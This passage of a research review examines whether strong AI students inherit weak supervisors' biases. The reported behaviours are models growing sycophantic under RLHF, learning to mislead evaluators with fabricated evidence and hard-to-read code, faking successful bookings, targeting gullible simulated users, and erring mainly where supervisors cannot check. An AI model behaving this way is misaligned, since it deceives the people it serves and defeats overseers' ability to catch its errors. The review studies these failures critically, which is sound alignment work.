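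The biases vary widely between models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested whether judges preferred answers padded with filler. Llama 3.3 70B strongly preferred the longer answer (+0.44), as did Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40), while GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12). *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that position bias was worse in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and almost absent in models that reason at length before answering. A weak supervisor is therefore likely to have a position bias that its student would not otherwise show.

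People also like long answers. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares systems that hold spoken conversations, human raters had a length bias of +12.9% and AI judges had one of +17.3%. The human raters showed almost no position bias. Part of any preference for length may be justified, since longer answers are often more complete, so tests with padding are more informative.

Human raters also share some biases more widely than others. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) had people compare answers that differed in length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Their average agreement was 71.9% for length and 85.7% for vagueness. Each pair received three votes, so the raters were unanimous on about one in six of the length pairs and more than half of the vagueness pairs. A student that learns from many people is more likely to inherit the preferences they share, because those do not average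 out.

### What passes on when a model learns from a judge

The closest test of whether students inherit a supervisor's biases used a supervisor larger than the student, the reverse of weak-to-strong training. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to judge answers, using verdicts and written feedback from GPT-4. The model was more accurate on standard tests than one taught by GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it also ranked GPT-4's own answers too highly.

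The researchers then kept only the training examples on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo had given the same verdict, and the bias towards GPT-4 remained. Because the verdicts were identical, the difference can only have come from the written feedback, so a supervisor can pass on a preference through its explanations even when someone has checked every label. However, the Mistral model is weaker than GPT-4, and a stronger student might have had more knowledge of its own to judge by.

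Fine-tuning can also weaken a bias. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) fine-tuned Llama models that preferred machine-written summaries to human ones. This reduced the preference in every case, most of all when people had written the training text. The larger of the two models changed much less and kept a strong preference. The models learned from texts rather than a judge's ratings, so the result shows only that further training doesn't always strengthen an existing bias.

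Evidence on style is weaker still. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), training a Llama model on as few as ten good answers raised its average score from an AI judge from 8.06 to about 8.85. Training on highly rated answers with planted flaws helped much less, but these scores don't show whether the model learned to produce the flaws.

None of these studies trains a stronger model on a weaker judge's labels and then looks for the judge's known bias in the student. The one-half condition gives some idea of what such a test might find. On pairs that people rate as equal, the judge prefers the longer answer 68.7% of the time. If the student can learn no other pattern in the judge's choices on these pairs, it will match the most labels by always choosing the longer answer. The judge's moderate preference would then become absolute in the student's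 verdicts, although the student's probabilities might still reflect the 68.7%.

Whether position bias passes to the student depends on the student's input. A student that compares two answers side by side can learn to favour the first. Many reward models score each answer separately, without any information about the order. If the order was random in training, the judge's position bias then acts like random errors on close pairs. In *PRIMEAPE*, the judges' choice followed the position in about 22% of pairs. If one answer in each of these pairs is really better, about half of their labels, or 11% of all labels, would be wrong, and the scoring model could not learn the rule behind these errors. It could still learn a length bias, because it can measure an answer's length without the other answer.

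### When a real bias is worse than random errors

Random errors make each label less valuable, but more labels can make up for them. For a balanced yes-or-no task, Xu and colleagues estimate that a label with random error rate η carries this share of the information in a correct one:

1 + η log₂ η + (1 − η) log₂(1 − η)

At PCAM's error rate of 27.2%, the share is about 16%, so 50,000 labels with random errors should be worth roughly 7,800 correct ones. In practice they were worth less. With ten expert labels added, they gave an AUC of 0.946, between the results for 1,000 expert labels (0.936) and 5,000 (0.970). BiomedCLIP's actual 50,000 labels gave 0.846, between the results for 50 expert labels (0.832) and 100 (0.868). At the same error rate, the labels with random errors were therefore worth at least ten times as many expert labels as BiomedCLIP's were.

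A real bias is therefore most harmful when labels are plentiful and the student can detect the feature behind the errors. The student's own knowledge may still protect it, unless it shares its supervisor's bias. Random errors can be more harmful than biased ones when the student has too few examples to average them out and the biased labels still rank cases roughly correctly, as with most of the diseases in the X-rays.

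That advantage may not last as the number of labels grows. With 100 expert labels, increasing BiomedCLIP's X-ray labels from 5,000 to 50,000 raised the students' average AUC only from 0.620 to 0.624. Students trained on labels with random errors should keep improving with more images, but the random control used only 5,000, so it is unclear whether they would have outperformed the students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels.

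## What happens when the supervisor's errors reward flattery?

A supervisor's slight preference for agreeable answers can become a strong habit in its student if the supervisor rates answers that the student writes. This could not happen in the image experiments because the supervisor labelled a fixed set of pictures.

The resulting behaviour, agreeing with users or praising them when they are wrong, is usually called sycophancy. There is good evidence that training on human feedback can increase it, but much less about how far this would go if the student were far more capable than its raters.

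### How a slight preference grows

Reinforcement learning from human feedback can turn a preference into a habit in three stages.

1. Raters compare answers and choose those that agree with them or sound convincing slightly more often than accuracy would justify.
2. A reward model, trained on these choices, learns to give such answers higher scores.
3. The student writes many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

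In the third stage, the student's own search makes its outputs correlate with the reward model's errors. Even if the reward model overrates only a few of the student's answers at first, training leads the student to write more answers like those.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. A typical reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often raters will choose one answer over the other. If raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 55% of the time, the difference is ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2. Training then raises the student's average score, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. Let β be the strength of the training, which is higher when the penalty is weaker. If every agreeing answer scores 0.2 more than every correcting one, the ideal result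 of training is

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(0.2β)

For a student that agrees with false claims 20% of the time at first, this gives:

| Strength of training (β) | Agrees with false claims |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

The raters' preference is 55 to 45 in every row. Under the formula, this preference does no harm to a student that never agrees with a false claim, because its odds of agreeing are zero and stay zero when multiplied. Sycophancy grows most when the student already sometimes agrees with false claims and sometimes doesn't.

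How often raters choose agreement is not enough to predict whether training will make a student more or less sycophantic. Suppose raters compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. They prefer the agreeing answer to nine of the corrections 60% of the time, but to the tenth, which is exceptionally clear, only 1% of the time. They choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, yet the tenth correction scores so well that the corrections' average score is higher than the agreeing answer's. Training would make this student less sycophantic, provided it sometimes writes the clear correction.

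### Choosing the best of 100 answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the student writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives its top score to 1% of candidate answers, and no other answer gets that score. The chance that at least one of 100 independent candidates is overrated in this way is

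1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The reward model will pick such an answer whenever there is one.

| Candidates | Chance of picking an overrated answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% |

In supervised training, random errors in 1% of the labels would hardly matter. By the earlier formula for balanced yes-or-no labels, 1,000 such labels would carry as much information as about 920 correct ones. The student sees wrong labels about as often as they occur, whereas best-of-N sampling favors answers whose scores are wrongly high.

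Random scoring errors would also spoil 63% of the choices. But the chosen answers would share nothing except their scores, so a student trained on them could not learn to write more answers like them. If the errors favour agreement, the chosen answers mostly agree with the user, and the student can learn to agree too.

The calculation assumes that good answers do not get the top score. If another 20% of candidates deserve and get the top score, and ties are broken at random, only about 5% of the choices are wrong. Search is therefore most dangerous where the student seldom writes a good answer, or where raters score flattery above accuracy. The calculation also assumes that the candidates are independent. If the 1% of errors all fall on one question in a hundred, where the reward model overrates every answer, the final choice is wrong on 1% of questions however many candidates there are.

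### How much do raters favour agreement?

The first large measurement came from Anthropic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences, on 23 features such as truthfulness. They then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But truthful answers also had an advantage, and no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

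Agreeing with the user is often right, so a preference for agreement is not necessarily an error. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had an AI grader judge both whether each user's claim deserved agreement and how far each answer agreed with it. They applied the grader to HH-RLHF and two newer datasets. The difference in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more than the other, minus the share in which it agreed less.

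| Collection | Difference overall | On valid factual claims | On invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is weak overall, and much of it occurs where agreement is appropriate. The clear exception is Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on answers to their own questions. They strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. Annotators in Community Alignment, who come from five countries, slightly favoured correcting such claims. The bias towards flattery in human feedback therefore depends on who rates the answers, what they ask about and how the researchers instruct them.

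Shapira and colleagues suggest one reason for such differences. People who rate answers to their own questions may share the misconception in the question, so an answer that agrees with it looks right to them. The researchers conjecture that having someone else rate the answers would reduce sycophancy. The three collections differ in too many other ways to test this.

Independent raters also make mistakes, especially when the wrong answer is persuasive. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote answers that either corrected or endorsed them. To make the endorsements persuasive, they sampled 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a preference model (or reward model) scored highest. Crowd workers without internet access usually preferred a detailed correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The preference model used to train Claude 2, a 2023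 assistant, preferred the endorsement to a bare correction 95% of the time. On the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the endorsement to a detailed correction 45% of the time.

### What training does with the preference

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on questions with known answers. In each prompt, the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one. The researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

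This measurement predicted how best-of-N sampling would affect sycophancy. As the student wrote more candidates, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the others. The reward model's overall effect on sycophancy therefore depends on the mix of prompts.

That may help explain why Anthropic's early results were mixed. Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's preference model to choose the best of up to 32 answers. The chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the poem mistakes became more common, as did feedback slanted towards what the user liked. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

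More recently, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and used it to train three open models. They found a large increase in how often the models gave in when a user disputed a correct answer.

| Student | Sycophancy before | Sycophancy after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
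|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 36.2% | 71.8% | 41.3 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.1% | 67.6% | 44.8 | 79.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.4% | 66.2% | 46.2 | 80.1 |

Sycophancy about doubled in all three, while helpfulness scores also rose sharply. A developer who looked only at helpfulness would have seen a success.

The reward model learned from the same collection in which Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a modest preference for agreement, most of it harmless. The two studies measure different things, and both results can be right because optimisation can magnify a small difference in scores, as in the calculation with β. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that agreement may deserve its reward in data full of valid claims, but a model may still learn from that data that agreement in general earns reward.

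AI judges can introduce the same error. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write a judge's scoring instructions for 20 desirable qualities, such as empathy and supportiveness. The request did not mention sycophancy, but some of the instructions rewarded it. The instructions for social harmony were to favour answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each quality, the researchers then trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on these instructions and another on instructions that favoured the opposite quality.

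| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement when the judge favoured the quality |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

After 1,000 steps, the difference had the same sign for all 20 qualities. It was still small, at 39.9% inappropriate agreement against 36.9%, and the researchers had selected qualities likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen qualities, the sign varied. The experiment shows that well-meant instructions can cause sycophancy, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

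### Answers that convince people without being right

Besides flattering a rater, a student can exploit them by learning to make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that ordinary training made models better at convincing real people that wrong answers were right.

In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. For the story questions, the reward came from a model trained on human judgements, either of this task or of chatbot answers in general. A program earned the reward by passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. The researchers then hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten programmers, who had ten minutes to judge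 each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more accurate than before. The trained models supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable fabricated evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers trained on the true reward instead, accuracy rose and the models misled people much less.

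A later examination of the code casts serious doubt on the story results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training program cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model's input did not include the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether the answer was true.

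Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full story and using a newer student. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they again withheld the text from both models, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as it had in the original setup. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming models. In the programming task, the program had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a strict length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

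The original authors replied that limited information is a realistic part of supervision, since hurried people cannot check a long text either. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the story from the reward model, but not from the student. A student that cannot find the right answer can improve its score only by sounding better, so its choice is weak evidence of what a more capable student would do. Neither version of the experiment tests the case that matters for weak-to-strong training, in which the student has read the story and the rater has not.

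Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they argue that the published figures probably overstate how strongly standard training acts on it. The finding about programs is weakened less than the one about stories, but nobody has repeated it without the cutting.

### Raters who expect the model to be right

People who oversee a capable model may favour its answers simply because they expect it to be right. Recchia and colleagues studied this in 2025 with questions that were hard for non-experts. In their first study, 192 participants talked to a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of the questions, and the researchers told them it was usually but not always right. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave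 no overall advantage.

In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Giving people time and a search engine may therefore strengthen a mistaken belief. The GPT-4 version dates from 2023, but the bias is a human one and may well be stronger when the model has a better record.

A rater who deferred completely to the student would approve every answer, so right and wrong answers would earn the same reward. If the student were right 75% of the time, 25% of the ratings would be wrong, all in the student's favor. If the student improved to 95%, the rater's error rate would fall to 5%, but the ratings would still contain no information about which answers are wrong.

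Real participants did not defer completely, and these studies did not train a model on their judgements. The researchers also reanalysed data from an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. The people's own knowledge probably explained some of the gain. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for longer were less likely to answer correctly. People may have relied on their own knowledge where they had it and deferred elsewhere, a strategy that works less well as models come to know more than their raters.

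### Feedback from the people who use a model

Developers can also train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users have a personal stake in the answer, and the conversation contains some information about the user who will rate it.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with simulated users. In each of several rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model talked with the users and was then trained on their ratings. In one setting, it played a therapist, and some users gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged a harmful wish, such as returning to drug use. In another, it tried to book a ticket and ran into an error that the user could not see.

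Despite its earlier safety training, the model learned to encourage the harmful wishes and to pretend that bookings had succeeded. When only 2% of the users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, it learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. The researchers had described these users as gullible or dependent, but in a further test the model could target them without that description.

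The one-half condition applies here too. The ratings are almost always sound across all users, but most of the ratings that matter are wrong among the 2%, so a student that can recognise this group scores best by treating it differently. Someone who checked a random sample of conversations would find the harmful behaviour in at most about 2% of them.

The risk is smaller with paid raters. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. The users in their experiments were language models that the researchers had scripted to have the weakness, so the results show what training does if some users rate this way, but not how many real users do.

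Something similar happened with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it wrote that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

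OpenAI later gave a fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Users' approval was part of both the training and the tests before release, so the tests failed to catch a model that had learned to win approval. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction.

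The episode is the best evidence that this problem can reach a widely used product, but it is not a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison with and without the new reward. It described its explanation as an early assessment.

Newer models still adjust their agreement to the person they are talking to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages that invited unwarranted agreement. Without any information about the user, the models' rates of unwarranted agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. Adding a short profile of the user before the message raised every model's rate, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference.

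The models also agreed more with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, averaging 34.2% with these users and 14.0% with the most open ones. The study does not show which part of the models' training caused this, but the range suggests that strong sycophancy is avoidable.

### A general rule or separate habits?

A student that has learned to flatter may have learned a general rule, "please the rater", or a few habits that happened to earn reward. A student that follows the general rule would look for new ways to please each new rater, while the habits would affect a student's behavior only where they apply.

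Some tests suggest that models generalise the bad behaviour they learn. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one setting consistently spread to related tasks, and often to very different settings. Beigi and colleagues trained a model to cheat on programming tests, and its sycophancy rose by 22.5 percentage points although nothing had rewarded it for agreeing with users. However, that model was trained solely to find weaknesses in a reward model while avoiding a detector, so an ordinary student's behaviour might transfer less.

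Other results suggest that these behaviours are more like separate habits. Williams and colleagues' models usually scored about the same on standard sycophancy tests after training as before, even when every simulated user had rewarded bad behaviour. In Claude 2's training, different kinds of sycophancy did not all increase together. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes an evaluation of twelve models that separated sycophancy into several stable biases of language and emotion, each of which grew with model capability.

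The programming experiment fits either interpretation. Training rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, and the programs also passed tests that people wrote later. The student may have learned how people check code, or it may have learned only to handle simple inputs correctly and neglect the rest.

A better test would change the rater's preferences. A student that follows the general rule should stop agreeing when it learns that its rater dislikes flattery, while one with a fixed habit should continue. The addition experiment by Harris and colleagues came close to such a test, since its prompts described how suggestible the evaluator was and the students adapted. But the descriptions had been useful in training, which encouraged the students to use them. The experiment shows that a model can learn to adapt to its rater, but it doesn't show that a model will do so without a description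 of the rater.

Together, these results suggest that students learn more than the exact behaviour that earned the reward, but less than a general rule to please everyone. Most of the evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models may generalise more broadly because they are better at inferring what a rater wants.

### A combination that few studies test

Testing how flattery affects weak-to-strong training requires a weak supervisor that overrates agreement, a stronger student that writes answers for it, and correct answers to score the student against. Few studies have all three, and the main experiments each lack at least one.

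| Experiment | What gave the reward | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Reward models and two simple tests, standing in for hurried people | A student more capable than its evaluators |
| Williams and colleagues | Language models playing users | Answers that are objectively right or wrong, in most settings |
| Beigi and colleagues | A reward model trained on people's choices | A student more capable than the people who made the choices |
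| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | An AI judge with written instructions | A student stronger than its judge |
| Harris and colleagues | A formula with a stated level of suggestibility | A real supervisor |

Williams and colleagues come closest to training a student stronger than its supervisor. They repeated their training with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, while an 8-billion-parameter model played the users in most settings. The larger students also learned harmful behaviour. But the simulated users were weak raters because of their script rather than because they were less capable than the student.

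In OpenAI's test with the supervisor's opinion in the prompt, the student was much stronger than the supervisor and the correct answers were known. But the student only labelled items and could not search for answers that its supervisor would overrate. Most of the work since Anthropic proposed its testbed in 2025 has used errors in automatic checkers or AI judges, where the true reward is easier to measure. How a student would treat a weaker supervisor that rewards agreement with its own views remains largely untested.

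## Does the evidence show that strong students deceive weak supervisors?

The evidence does not show deception in the usual sense. When a second goal competes with the supervisor's labels, many of the student's new mistakes do fall on items that the supervisor could not judge. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) called this weak-to-strong deception in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*. But uncertain labels could produce the same pattern in a student that has learned nothing about its supervisor, and the published experiments do not rule this out.

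### How the deception score works

Yang and colleagues define weak-to-strong deception as a student behaving well where its supervisor is knowledgeable and badly where the supervisor is not. They looked for it by having a weak supervisor teach the student to prefer harmless replies while a second training goal pulled the student in a different direction. Developers often face such conflicts, because the most helpful reply to a dangerous request may be a harmful one. Yang and colleagues expected the student to lose some accuracy on harmlessness and wanted to know on which items.

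Each item is a prompt with two replies, one of which the dataset marks as the harmless choice. A model's confidence is the probability it gives to that reply, so a confidence below 0.5 counts as a wrong answer. The researchers count an item as known to a model if the model's confidence is at least 0.75. All other items count as unknown, including those on which the model is confidently wrong. The researchers use the ceiling model to measure what the student knows.

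This splits the items into four regions. The table shows invented counts for a test of 4,000 items, of which a student trained without the conflict gets 2,800 right.

| Who knows the item | Right without the conflict | Of these, wrong with the conflict | Expected order of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 700 | 150 | First |
| Supervisor only | 300 | 50 | Second |
| Both | 1,300 | 60 | Third |
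| Student only | 500 | 140 | Last |

The expected order is Yang and colleagues' own. They reason that a student should first lose the items it is unsure about. Next should come items that the supervisor knows, because the supervisor could notice those mistakes. Items that only the student knows should go last, since they are the main benefit of weak-to-strong training and nobody would notice their loss. The deception score is the share of the losses that fall there:

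deception score = lost items known only to the student ÷ all lost items

In the example, the score is 140 ÷ 400 = 0.35.

The score does not depend on how much accuracy the student loses overall. Suppose the conflict also leads the student to get 250 items right that it would otherwise have got wrong. Its accuracy then falls by only 3.75 percentage points (150 items in 4,000), but its score is still 0.35.

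Yang and colleagues treat any score above zero as a sign of deception, because they expect no losses among the items known only to the student. This threshold is low, because two training runs with the same goals but different random seeds will usually disagree on some items, and a few of those will be items known only to the student. The researchers ran each experiment only once because of the cost, so we can't tell how high the score would be if only the seed had changed.

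### Two ways to create a conflict

The main experiments used CAI-Harmless, a public dataset of comparisons between replies. The researchers drew three sets of 4,000 comparisons from it. They trained the supervisors and the ceiling models on the true labels of the first set, had the supervisors label the second set for the students, and tested every model on the third.

They created the conflict in two ways.

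- **A direct reward for harmful predictions.** Whenever the student's confidence in the harmless reply falls below 0.5 during training, an extra term rewards it for moving further towards the harmful one. This term has half the weight of the supervisor's labels.
- **Added helpfulness data.** The student also trains on 4,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF that teach it to prefer helpful replies. These labels are correct and don't come from the supervisor.

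The first experiments trained reward models. GPT-2 models of four sizes served as supervisors and students, and two larger OPT models, with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, were additional students. Each student received the probability that its supervisor assigned to each reply. All the deception scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, mostly when the smallest GPT-2 was the supervisor. Stronger students had higher scores under the same supervisor, and a given student's score was lower when its supervisor was stronger.

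Yang and colleagues then tested preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred replies. Here the student was trained only on which reply its supervisor preferred, without any probabilities. The researchers added Mistral 7B and later three Llama models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They found the same pattern with two training methods, SimPO and DPO. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models of the same size also had different scores, so the researchers conclude that a student's ability matters and not just its size.

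The pattern held across several changes to the setup. It appeared with confidence thresholds of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85, and the scores fell when the researchers halved the weight of the harmful reward. It also appeared in a small test of honesty, in which students learned from supervisors to refuse unanswerable questions and from 2,000 other items to be helpful.

However, weak-to-strong training sometimes failed in these experiments. In the preference tests with SimPO, the students of the two smallest GPT-2 supervisors were less accurate than the supervisors themselves. These pairs also had the widest gaps in ability, where the scores should be highest. Some high scores may therefore come from students that had barely learned the task.

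### Uncertain labels leave a thin margin

The student gains nothing from its supervisor's ignorance in either conflict. The supervisor labels its 4,000 items once and never sees the student's answers, and the training doesn't reward unnoticed mistakes. A student trained on human approval, by contrast, can earn a higher reward by misleading its rater.

A simpler explanation for the pattern is that a student that learns from uncertain labels will be only slightly confident in the right answer, so a small change in its log-odds is enough to make it wrong. Suppose a supervisor gives the harmless reply a probability of 0.95 on one item and 0.55 on another, and the student learns to match both. Helpfulness training then lowers the student's log-odds for the harmless reply by 0.5 on each item.

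| Supervisor's label | Student's confidence before | Student's confidence after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | Still right |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.43 | Lost |

The student loses the item its supervisor was unsure about, although the push was the same on both.

The training objective also penalizes the student less for departing from uncertain labels. Lowering the student's confidence to 0.45 adds about 0.02 to the loss on the uncertain item and 0.59 on the confident one. A student trained to balance two goals will therefore tend to depart first from the least certain labels. These labels belong to the items that the supervisor does not know, but the student can respond this way without any concept of a supervisor.

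The argument also applies when the student is trained only on which reply the supervisor preferred. If a supervisor has low confidence on some kind of item, it will usually mislabel more items of that kind. The student then trains on similar items with conflicting labels and again becomes less confident.

The one example that Yang and colleagues examine in detail fits this account. A user asks how to steal electricity. The supervisor is a GPT-2 model, the student is Mistral 7B, and helpfulness data creates the conflict.

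| Model | Confidence in the harmless reply |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.43 |
| Ceiling model | 0.99 |
| Student without the conflict | 0.53 |
| Student with the conflict | 0.30 |

The study counts this as an item that the student knows, because the ceiling model's confidence is 0.99. But the student trained on weak labels only barely favored the right answer even before the conflict. The same fall in log-odds would have lowered a confidence of 0.85 to 0.68, and the answer would still have been right. A single item can't show how common this is, though the researchers chose it to illustrate deception.

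Yang and colleagues expect a student to first give up what it is unsure about. The weakly trained student was very unsure about this item, so their reasoning predicts this loss when applied to that student. The item looks like one the student should give up last only because the study measures the student's knowledge in a different copy of the model.

The direct reward for harmful predictions creates a second problem. It applies only when the student's confidence is below 0.5, which should happen most often on items with wrong or nearly even labels, so the reward goes mostly to predictions on items the supervisor does not know. Yang and colleagues give a related reason for testing one remedy only with the helpfulness data. A student trained only on items its supervisor knew would rarely make the harmful predictions that trigger the reward.

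Work on calibration gives the thin-margin explanation some indirect support. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the same dataset with three sets of the same size. They proved that a student's calibration stays close to its supervisor's when their predictions are close. For yes-or-no tasks, their result implies

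difference in calibration error ≤ √(1 − e^(−d))

where d is the average divergence between the two models' predictions. If d is 0.01, the calibration errors can differ by at most about 0.10. A student that fits its supervisor's labels closely will therefore tend to take on its supervisor's uncertainty as well. But the result concerns averages over all items and does not show how confident a student will be on any particular one.

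Yao and colleagues also found that larger models tended to be worse calibrated, so confidence above a fixed threshold of 0.75 is a less reliable sign of knowledge. If a larger ceiling model is overconfident, more of its right answers will pass the threshold, and the region known only to the student will grow even if the model knows no more than a smaller one. Trying other thresholds does not remove this problem.

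Even if thin margins explain the whole effect, the effect could still be dangerous, because a developer who relied on the weak supervisor to check the student's answers would miss many of the mistakes that the second goal caused.

### Do the study's own checks rule this out?

Yang and colleagues considered another explanation that doesn't involve deception. A stronger student knows more items that its supervisor does not, so more of its losses would fall among those items by chance. With GPT-2 XL as the supervisor, they compared the deception score with the share of all test items that only the student knew. As students got stronger, the score rose faster than that share, especially with the direct reward for harm. They conclude that the score probably rises mainly because stronger models have a greater tendency to deceive.

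This check assumes that a student with no such tendency would lose items evenly across regions. But thin margins would make such a student lose a larger share of the items that its supervisor does not know. Suppose these items make up 40% of the test but 60% of the losses, and two students lose exactly the same items. The first student's ceiling model knows a quarter of the items that the supervisor does not know, and the second's knows three-quarters. These shares also hold among the lost items that the supervisor does not know.

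| Student | Items known only to the student | Deception score |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 10% | 0.15 |
| Stronger | 30% | 0.45 |

The region grows by 20 percentage points and the score by 30, although both students lose the same items. The score rises faster only because more of those items now count as known to the student. Both figures triple in this example, so a score that grew proportionally faster than the region would need another explanation. Stronger students of the same supervisor might have thinner margins on the items they could have learned, or they might in fact respond to their supervisor's ignorance.

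A better check would compare lost and kept items on which the student was equally confident before the conflict, but Yang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

They also looked for deception without any conflict by comparing a student trained only on weak labels with the ceiling model. They measured what share of the student's extra mistakes were on items that the ceiling model knew but the supervisor didn't. This share was mostly well above zero and rose with the gap in ability, although it was lower than the scores with a conflict.

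The researchers warn that this result is ambiguous. For a stronger student, a larger share of the items it could have known may have wrong labels, and the researchers could not separate the effect of those labels from active deception. The measure itself creates this ambiguity. If the supervisor gets an item wrong, its confidence in the right answer is below 0.5, so the item always counts as unknown to the supervisor. A student that only copies its supervisor's mistakes will therefore get a high score whenever the ceiling model knows the right answers.

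Yang and colleagues argue that the experiments with a conflict avoid this difficulty because they use the student without the conflict as the reference. This removes the items that the student already got wrong because of weak labels, but not those that weak labels left it barely getting right, like the question about electricity.

### Did better labels help?

Yang and colleagues tried three ways of lowering the deception score. Thin margins could explain all three results, but the results don't prove that explanation.

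The first was to train only on correct labels in which the supervisor had at least 0.75 confidence. The researchers reduced the helpfulness data to match. They had suspected that students learned what their supervisor didn't know from its wrong labels. But removing those labels did not lower the scores, and the researchers suggest that a student might instead infer what its supervisor knows from the kinds of items it receives.

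That is possible, but a simpler reason the filter would fail is that it removes the misleading labels on difficult items without replacing them with correct ones. The student then has no training on those items and may still be unsure about them at test time. OpenAI's chess models that were trained only on easy puzzles had a similar limitation.

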